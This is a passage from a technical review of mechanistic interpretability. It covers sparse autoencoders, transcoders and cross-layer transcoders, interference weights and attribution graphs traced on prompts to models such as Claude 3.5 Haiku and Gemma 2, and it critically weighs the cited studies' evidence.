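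The 30% figure may overstate how much the disagreement matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in a new training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAE's success at reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In an artificial setting where they knew the true features, they also found that different runs could recover the same small subspace but divide it up differently. The circle of weekdays suggests how this could happen. Several arrows spread around the circle can describe it about as well after they are all turned by ten degrees, so different runs could find the same plane but different arrows. The choice of seed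 is therefore less of a concern for a researcher who relies on a common, strong latent than for one who relies on a rare latent. Either can check whether the latent reappears by training a second SAE with a different seed.

Even a reproducible latent might not reflect something the network has learned. SAEs can score nearly as well for interpretability on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, probably because a random network still receives real text. Each token has its own embedding, which the residual stream carries forward, so an SAE can learn an easily labeled latent that responds to "Tuesday" in a model that has learned nothing about days. An easy label is therefore poor evidence that the network computes anything with the feature, though latents in trained networks can still be meaningful.

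### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers test how much of a layer an SAE has captured by running the rest of the network on the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues reported the result as *pretraining compute recovered*, which is the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the loss measured with the reconstructions, as a share of the original model's training compute. Bushnaq prefers this kind of measure to "loss recovered".

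In June 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens and activations from one point five-sixths of the way through the network. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE's "loss recovered" was 98.2%.

Both numbers are correct. "Loss recovered" makes the SAE look good because the baseline is a model with its residual stream zeroed, which performs very badly. The compute measure makes the same SAE look much worse, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate increase in loss corresponds to a very large cut in compute. The 10% figure is more informative about whether the SAE has captured what makes a strong model strong. However, it comes from one SAE on a model first released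 in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what the best dictionaries can do today.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, though probably not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of SAEs of many sizes, and the curves fitted much better when they included a constant error that remains at any size. They suggest that some of the activations may consist of other kinds of structure, or of noise. Sharkey and colleagues report that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of the error's direction and size, which points towards structure because random noise would not be predictable in this way. They also cite a study of GPT-2 small in which SAE reconstructions lowered performance by 40% when the SAEs were trained on general text, but by only 10% when they were trained on data for the task.

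A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found a network's true parts either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this by training a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active on any token, so the layer's output was always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. The researchers then trained an SAE on one layer's output, giving it the same number of latents as the layer had neurons and allowing eight to be active at a time. It reconstructed the output well, with a normalised squared error of 0.038. But the average cosine similarity between each neuron's true vector and the nearest dictionary vector was only 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. (The nearest of 8,192 random directions in a space of that size would score about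 0.24.) The SAE had found vectors related to the true ones, but most of them pointed in substantially different directions.

This model is tiny, and its designers forced its neurons to be sparse, so the true features of an ordinary network may be arranged differently. But an SAE is unlikely to do better in that case, because it struggled even on a test that closely matched its assumptions.

### Tests against simpler methods

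An SAE with imperfect parts could still be useful. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of task. In *detection*, they use activations to tell whether a text involves some concept. In *steering*, they change activations while the model generates text, for instance by adding a latent's dictionary vector, to make the model mention the concept.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results showing that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE latents did. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on the raw activations with labelled examples. Their advantage was greatest on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. These results were a large part of why the team gave SAEs lower priority.

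In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on both detection and steering. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and publicly available SAEs for two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of the SAE's latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including some made deliberately difficult by using a related word in another sense. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

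| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

*Difference in means* is a simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks and used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train one.

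The last two rows of the table help explain why the SAEs did poorly at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So a suitable latent often existed, but selecting by label had picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader themes. However, needing labelled examples to find the right latent removes the method's main advantage over a probe, and on these texts it barely beat counting words. Better selection also did not improve steering.

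A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underestimated how well SAEs can steer models. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench for several forums, but scored lower than prompting.

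In one of their sample successes, with an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. In another, with a "China" latent turned up, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judging was imperfect too. With a "Spain" latent turned up, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish but scored zero on whether it had included the concept.

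The paper's evidence for its title is weaker than it seems. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the latents and tags that matched best, whereas AxBench had sampled concepts from the existing labels. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than it had in AxBench, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, but the LoRA score they used for comparison came from AxBench's concepts. They could not get the method to work well on Llama 3.1 8B. More interestingly, removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Latents that predicted a topic usually also made the model write about it, which is some evidence that the model uses those directions. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for production systems.

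### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of these comparisons involve concepts that someone has already named. A researcher can collect examples of such a concept and train a probe, and there is now little reason to expect an SAE to do better. Unlike a probe, though, an SAE can help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for, because it needs no list of concepts in advance. The researcher can read through the latents that are active on a puzzling text and find one that suggests a new hypothesis.

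Sharkey and colleagues mention a case from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers found a single SAE latent that tracked grammaticality more accurately than the official labels did. Because the SAE was trained without those labels, it could help expose their errors, whereas a probe trained on the labels would have been trained to reproduce them.

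Failing to find a latent for a concept is much weaker evidence about the network than finding one. Sharkey and colleagues report that some SAEs trained on general text have no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on the same network with user conversations do have one. The difference comes from the SAEs' training data. Someone who finds no latent for deception in an SAE's dictionary therefore cannot yet conclude that the network doesn't represent deception.

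## What transcoders add

Researchers designed transcoders to show how a layer turns its input into its output, which an SAE leaves out. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that differs from an SAE mainly in its training target. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce the vector it receives. The transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation with a small number of active latents, and researchers can run the network with the transcoder in the layer's place.

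### Definitions

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first thorough test. They define a transcoder and its loss as

z = ReLU(E · x + c)

ŷ = D · z + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where x is the vector that the MLP layer reads from the residual stream. The other symbols mean the same as they do for an SAE. Row i of E is the encoder vector of latent i, and column i of D is its decoder vector. These two vectors can now stand for different things. A latent could read "Polish surname" and write "Poland", which would be a step of computation.

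Similar latents often turn up in the transcoders of several layers, so a researcher has to look at many copies of what seems to be one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reduced this repetition with the *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT. Each of its latents reads from the stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The CLT's prediction for the output of MLP layer m is

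ŷ(m) = D(1→m) · z(1) + D(2→m) · z(2) + … + D(m→m) · z(m) + b(m)

where z(1) holds the latents that read at layer 1, and D(1→m) holds the vectors they write to layer m. The latents of all layers train together.

CLTs take a lot of compute and memory. For a 16-layer model, a CLT needs 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoder matrices, compared with 16 for ordinary transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B. The model's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, so the CLT has about 18 billion decoder weights, while the model itself has about one billion weights. Their CLTs explained roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Many researchers still use a separate transcoder for each layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this for the Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 latents per transcoder.

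### Fixed connections between latents

The main attraction of transcoders is that they give a connection between two latents a strength that doesn't depend on the text. Suppose latent i belongs to an early layer and latent j to a later one. When latent i is active, it adds its decoder vector dᵢ, scaled by its activation zᵢ, to the residual stream. Latent j takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector eⱼ. Latent i's direct contribution to latent j, before the ReLU, is therefore

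zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ changes with the input. The dot product in brackets is a constant that anyone can compute from the trained weights without running the model. (Many models also rescale the stream before each layer, which multiplies the contribution by a factor that does vary.)

SAEs on either side of an MLP layer can't give the connection between two latents a fixed strength that holds on every text. Suppose a neuron in the layer computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two SAE latents before the layer, and a latent after the layer responds to this neuron. Raising p from 0 to 1 raises the later latent by 1 if q is 1, but does nothing if q is 0. The connection from p therefore has strength 1 on some texts and 0 on others, and in a real layer thousands of neurons turn on and off in this way. A researcher can measure the strength on one text or average it over many,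 but neither number shows how p and q combine. A transcoder can have a latent that computes ReLU(p + q − 1). Both incoming connections then have strength 1 on every text, and the latent's threshold shows that neither input is enough alone.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the constants to work out what latents do without looking at any text that activates them. In one method, they took the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

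The researchers then chose a latent at random from the ninth layer and traced its inputs, using activations on particular texts but keeping the words hidden. The strongest inputs came from latents that responded to semicolons, years such as 1973, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that the chosen latent responded to semicolons inside academic citations. When they looked at the texts, they found semicolons in strings like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a better test than labelling a latent from its top examples, because they made their prediction before seeing the texts, but they report only a few such cases.

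Dunefsky and colleagues also compared latents with neurons on a task that other researchers had studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a two-digit ending later than 37, and one MLP layer is responsible for much of this behaviour. They kept only the few most variable units in this layer. With fewer than 24 units left, the transcoder's latents preserved the behaviour better than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raised the score of every year about equally. Even without that latent, the transcoder never quite matched the original model.

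### Comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. For the same number of active latents, transcoders damaged the model's predictions as little as SAEs did, or less. SAEs might have been expected to do better, because an SAE's input is the same vector it has to produce. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap. In a blind evaluation of 50 random latents of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

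Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, fixed the number of active latents exactly, using the top-k rule. They also introduced the *skip transcoder*, which adds a learned matrix S directly from input to output:

ŷ = D · z + S · x + b

They scored interpretability with the usual test, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. Guessing would be right half the time.

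| Model and active latents | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia 160M, 32 | Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | Detection accuracy | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | Increase in loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Detection accuracy | 75.8% | not reported | 79.6% |
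| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Increase in loss | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder's latents are more interpretable than the SAE's, but it damages the model slightly more. It also did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which is odd and suggests that some of these differences are noise from training. The skip transcoder has the most interpretable latents of the three and damages the model least. With 32 active latents, a plain transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while an MLP layer typically responds along many more. The skip transcoder's matrix S can reproduce the part of that response that is the same on every input.

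Some of the transcoder's accuracy comes from S, an ordinary dense matrix whose function nobody has explained. Paulo and colleagues left that question for later work. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, as one would expect, since both methods are under the same pressure towards sparsity. Interpretability scores of the kind used here can barely distinguish trained transformers from random ones, so a lead of a few points isn't strong evidence that transcoders find better parts.

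The results seem to hold outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise over several steps. Its early blocks process the image and the text prompt with separate weights. They trained three transcoders and three SAEs for both kinds of data, at an early, a middle and a late block, that differed only in their inputs. At matched L0, the transcoders' errors were similar or modestly lower in all six comparisons. The layer's inputs change substantially between denoising steps, so both kinds of network also received the step number. Without it, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents.

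Predicting an MLP layer's output can be as easy as copying it, plausibly because a transcoder can use the same computation as the layer. The layer computes B · ReLU(A · x), so a transcoder could match it exactly by setting its encoder E to A and its decoder D to B. An SAE receives only the sum of the neurons' outputs and has to infer which neurons contributed. In the small story model where Korznikov and colleagues allowed eight active neurons per token, the SAE did this badly, but a top-k transcoder could in principle have copied the layer. Real layers have too many active neurons for a sparse transcoder to copy, so it has to compute the same outputs another way.

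### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

Cao and colleagues count the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, because each latent reads along one direction and writes along another, like a piece of a weight matrix. But a transcoder is trained only on pairs of the layer's inputs and outputs, never on its weights, and different calculations can produce the same pairs.

Suppose a layer applies ReLU separately to each of three input coordinates, and the training data contain only (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1). A transcoder with three latents, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃), would copy the layer. It would have one latent active on each of the first three data points and three on the last, or 1.5 on average.

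A different transcoder reduces the average to 1. Its first latent computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and writes to output 1, and two others do the same for x₂ and x₃, writing to outputs 2 and 3. A fourth computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1,1,1).

| Input | Layer's output | Active latent | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) | first | (1,0,0) |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) | second | (0,1,0) |
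| (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) | third | (0,0,1) |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | fourth | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1,0), not in the training data | (1,1,0) | none | (0,0,0) |
| (2,2,0), not in the training data | (2,2,0) | fourth | (2,2,2) |

The second transcoder has no error on the training data and is sparser, so training should favor it. Testing it on more data of the same kind would not reveal a problem. Yet it misses both active inputs in (1,1,0), and on (2,2,0) it produces a third output even though the third input is zero.

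Its connection strengths are also wrong. They are fixed, but they describe the transcoder rather than the layer. An earlier latent that writes to x₁ has a connection of −1 to the latents for outputs 2 and 3, so a researcher would conclude that x₁ suppresses those outputs. In the layer, x₁ has no effect on them.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that transcoders can learn this kind of solution through ordinary training. The note, from Anthropic's interpretability team, is labelled very preliminary. Its layer computes the absolute value of each number in the input, using two ReLU neurons per number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When trained only on random, sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a latent that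 detected this input and produced the whole output, although the layer itself processes it like any other input. The latents for the three separate places shifted so that they stayed off when this input appeared.

A transcoder can memorise an input that the layer hasn't only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training rewards sparsity. Both conditions are normal for language models, since text is full of stock phrases and licence notices. The problem is hard to spot in practice because language models probably memorise some of those phrases themselves, so a latent for a whole phrase could reflect memorisation in the layer or only in the transcoder.

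Olah considers this a more serious failing than any in SAEs. A transcoder is meant to describe how the network computes, and that description can be false even if every latent is easy to label. An SAE with clear latents and a low error gives a valid description of what the activations contain, even if it is awkward to use.

One possible remedy uses the layer's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1,1,1) in the example above, nudging x₁ changes only output 1 of the layer. In the second transcoder, the only active latent writes to all three outputs, so the same nudge changes all of them. The layer and the transcoder give the same answer here but respond differently to small changes, so comparing their Jacobians can expose the difference using only the training data. Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, estimated with little compute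 using random nudges, and the memorising latent disappeared, though some others remained slightly off. It is unclear how well this would work on a language model. Superposition should add small accidental entries to the real Jacobian, so a perfect match isn't desirable, and a transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active.

Olah also gives a reason to think the damage is limited. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in different ways, but if their memory contents also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Single-layer transcoders have to match the network's output after every MLP layer, so their computation can differ from the network's only within each layer.

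A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to the outputs of several layers. This makes CLTs more compact than single-layer transcoders, but it can also hide the intermediate steps that researchers want to see. Suppose layer 1 turns "Polish surname" into "Poland" and layer 2 turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Two single-layer transcoders would need an active latent each. A CLT can use one latent that detects the surname at layer 1, then writes "Poland" to that layer's output and "Warsaw" to the next layer's. If someone replaced "Poland" with "France" between the layers, the network would switch to "Paris", but the CLT's latent would still write "Warsaw". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of error in a toy model of logical operations with a known circuit, where CLTs replaced multi-step chains with sums of one-step shortcuts.

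### Interference weights

Even if every latent were right, many of the connections between them would be meaningless. They all pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so decoder and encoder vectors overlap by accident. The three arrows at 120 degrees show this on a small scale. If one layer writes three features along the arrows and the next has a latent to read each one, the three connections we want have strength 1, but the dot products also produce six connections of −½ between unrelated features. Anthropic's researchers call these *interference weights*, connections that superposition creates and that are useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

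In their toy networks, Olah and colleagues could tell useful connections from interference by training a second network from a different random seed. The useful connections were similar in both networks, while the interference was unrelated. Interference is not always weak. In an earlier one-layer language model, the strengths of apparently real and accidental connections overlapped for a base64 latent. Interference was the main reason Anthropic's team turned to graphs of latents on single prompts, where a connection matters only if the latent it starts from is active.

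Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to separate the two kinds in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, keeping the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They then wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, latents and outputs, including those through attention. There were 331 million, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

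They scored connections in two ways. A connection's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities on average. Its *helpfulness* is how much removing it raises the loss, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness is closer to what they wanted to know, but calculating it for every connection would have taken too much compute, even in this model.

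Their clearest example of interference comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. The correct continuation after "IN" is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" goes to the output "utions". That output never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness drops "utions" and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

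The strongest connections are sometimes helpful. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, they raised the scores of fragments of Chinese characters.

Across the whole model, the most effective connections were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the ranking, helpful and harmful connections were mixed together. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of connections, the loss rose by only 0.01 from its starting value of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still some 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1%, about as many connections as the model has parameters, its predictions became much worse.

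A better way of ranking connections probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half had positive helpfulness on average, though many of the effects were tiny. More encouragingly, about 2.4% of the connections accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, but nobody has found a way to identify them with little computation or tested a model that keeps only those.

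Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mostly in the parts they chose. Their transcoder had several polysemantic latents, and they treated each token as a separate unit. If the model works with groups such as "tokens that end a French word", a single rule about the group becomes thousands of helpful connections between tokens. They suggest judging a decomposition by how many of its connections one can remove without hurting the model, and theirs does poorly by that standard.

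## Circuits traced on a single prompt

Anthropic's interpretability team avoids much of the interference between latents by tracing connections on one prompt at a time, a method it described in *Circuit Tracing*. For each prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how strongly the active latents influenced one another and the output. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

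### The replacement model

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. Their largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. For the research model, the figures were 10 million and 88.

They then run the model with the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP layer's output, leaving the attention layers unchanged, and call the result the *replacement model*. The 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out easy tokens, on which the two would probably agree more often. Errors build up because earlier predictions distort the residual stream that later layers read. Haiku's CLT had nearly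 twice the reconstruction error of the research model's (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

The replacement model disagrees with the original too often to be a reliable guide to any particular output, so the researchers adjust it to each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record, for every layer and token, the difference between the MLP layer's output and the CLT's prediction. They add these differences, called error terms, back as constants. They also hold fixed how each attention head divided its attention in that run and how much the model rescaled the residual stream. The resulting *local replacement model* has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the latents are right, because the error terms would produce it even if the CLT were useless.

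Once the attention and the rescaling are frozen, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain between one latent and the next, so each latent's direct influence on a later one has a definite size.

### Calculating an edge

The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from one node to a later one has the strength

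source's activation × connecting weight

where the connecting weight is the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input.

In an example with invented numbers and a two-dimensional residual stream, a "Texas" latent has an activation of 4 on the token "Dallas". A "say Austin" latent in a later layer reads from the stream at the last token of the prompt.

1. For each unit of activation, the "Texas" latent writes its decoder vector, (1, ½), into the stream at "Dallas".
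2. An attention head at the last token gives 60% of its attention to "Dallas" and copies what is there unchanged. It adds 0.6 × (1, ½) = (0.6, 0.3) to the stream at the last token.
3. The model halves the stream before the later layer reads it, which leaves (0.3, 0.15).
4. The "say Austin" latent has the encoder vector (½, 1). The dot product is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, which is the connecting weight.

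The edge is therefore 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A real latent in a CLT writes to several layers, and its contribution can pass through many attention heads, so the connecting weight is a sum over all these routes.

The edges into a latent add up to its total input. If a "say a capital" latent contributes 0.9 and an error term contributes −0.2, the "say Austin" latent receives 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.9. The latents in these CLTs output zero if their input is below a learned threshold and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If the threshold is 1.5, the input is above it, so the latent's activation is 1.9.

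### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each one influences the output through all routes. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then scale the weights entering each node to sum to 1. The strength of a route is the product of its edge weights. If latent A supplies half the input to latent B, and B supplies 40% of the input to the output token, then A has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through B, plus any influence through other routes. Because the method ignores signs, a latent that lowers the answer's score can rank as high as one that raises it.

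By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then prune the edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they sort the latents into groups by hand. For example, when the model abbreviated an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" to DAG, three latents were active on "Digital", each responding to different capitalisation or contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried clustering latents automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

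The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing a group of latents and observing the effect on the original network. They usually set the latents to a negative multiple of their normal values, calculate how this would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and insert the altered outputs into the original network. The later layers then run as usual, except that attention stays frozen.

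This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If latent A writes along the direction that latent B reads, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the researchers calculated the edge from those same two vectors. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and say the informative part is whether the effects further along match the graph. They also typically choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They use negative values because setting the latents to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect this is because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

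### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might carry out the same two steps in its layers, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas fed into a group for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" fed into a group that raises the scores of capital cities in general. Both groups fed into latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contained direct edges from the Dallas latents to "Austin".

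Before running any tests, the researchers fixed the labels and the groups. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model:

- With the Dallas group suppressed, the Texas group's activity fell, while the "say a capital" group hardly changed. The model named the capitals of other states.
- With the "capital" group suppressed, the "say a capital" group's activity fell, while the Texas group hardly changed.
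- With the "say a capital" group suppressed, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

Their most direct test of the intermediate step was to swap in a different state. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a California group where the Texas group had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Latents that did not represent a US state could also change the answer, but the researchers had to activate some of them more strongly.

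The changes in the model's answers are the strongest evidence, as Lindsey and colleagues also say, because the edge calculations don't guarantee them. They show that Haiku's answer depends on something that represents the state, and that later layers can combine it with the request for a capital. The evidence for the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" is weaker, because the researchers inferred it from the graph and none of these interventions isolates it. Suppressing Dallas cuts both routes, and swapping the state changes only the route through Texas. The graph's estimate of how much each route contributed is also untested.

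### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. They chose their published examples from these successes. They believe that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for the 18-layer model more systematically. They removed each latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how later latents changed in the original model. The graphs predicted the ranking of these effects by size fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect ranking). They also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably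 over further layers. A claim about one latent's effect on the next few layers is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain.

A case study also leaves open how general a mechanism is. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made the model steer its second line towards "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may lack latents for some words, or the model may not always plan. When they activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can use such a plan in many poems, but not that it normally makes one.

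### Other models and automatic grouping

Anthropic later released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed on its fellowship programme. It calculates and displays attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set latents to chosen values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents and graphs. Draye and colleagues connected their own software for training CLTs to *circuit-tracer*. They trained the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs, so academic groups can now train CLTs for small models.

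Reading a graph still takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Birardi and Paulo replaced manual grouping of latents with fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The rules group latents by where they are active across these prompts. A latent that is always strongest on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group. A latent that is strongest on small words such as "is" and "the" whenever "capital" comes next goes into a "say capital" group.

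They tested the groups on Google's Gemma 2 2B with the Dallas prompt and its equivalents for the other 49 states. For each of the other states, they suppressed that state's groups, activated the groups from the Dallas graph and checked whether the model answered "Austin".

| Latents activated | Successful swaps, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 |
| Most influential latents in the graph, ignoring groups | 6 |
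| Random latents, same number and layers | 0 |

The comparison with random latents rules out the possibility that any large enough disturbance would change the answer. The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to favour either kind of grouping. The automatic method saves labour but does not shorten the explanation, since its groups contained 458 latents and the hand-made groups only 21.

When Birardi and Paulo swapped every state for every other, they succeeded on 73% of 2,450 pairs. The method did about as well when the task was to name a book's author from one of its characters (78%), but worse when it was to name the founder of the company behind a product (42%) or give a painter's first name (19%). With random latents, the success rate never exceeded 8%. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, Birardi and Paulo let attention change during the intervention, which makes the test harder to pass.

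However, they counted a swap as successful if it worked for any of seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, and they searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. They gave the random latents the same advantages, so the comparison is fair. One of the seven combinations, though, changes only the groups for the answer, and activating "say Austin" could make a model say "Austin" without any step through Texas. The swaps are good evidence that the labels fit the groups, but weaker evidence that the model gets from the city to the capital through the state.

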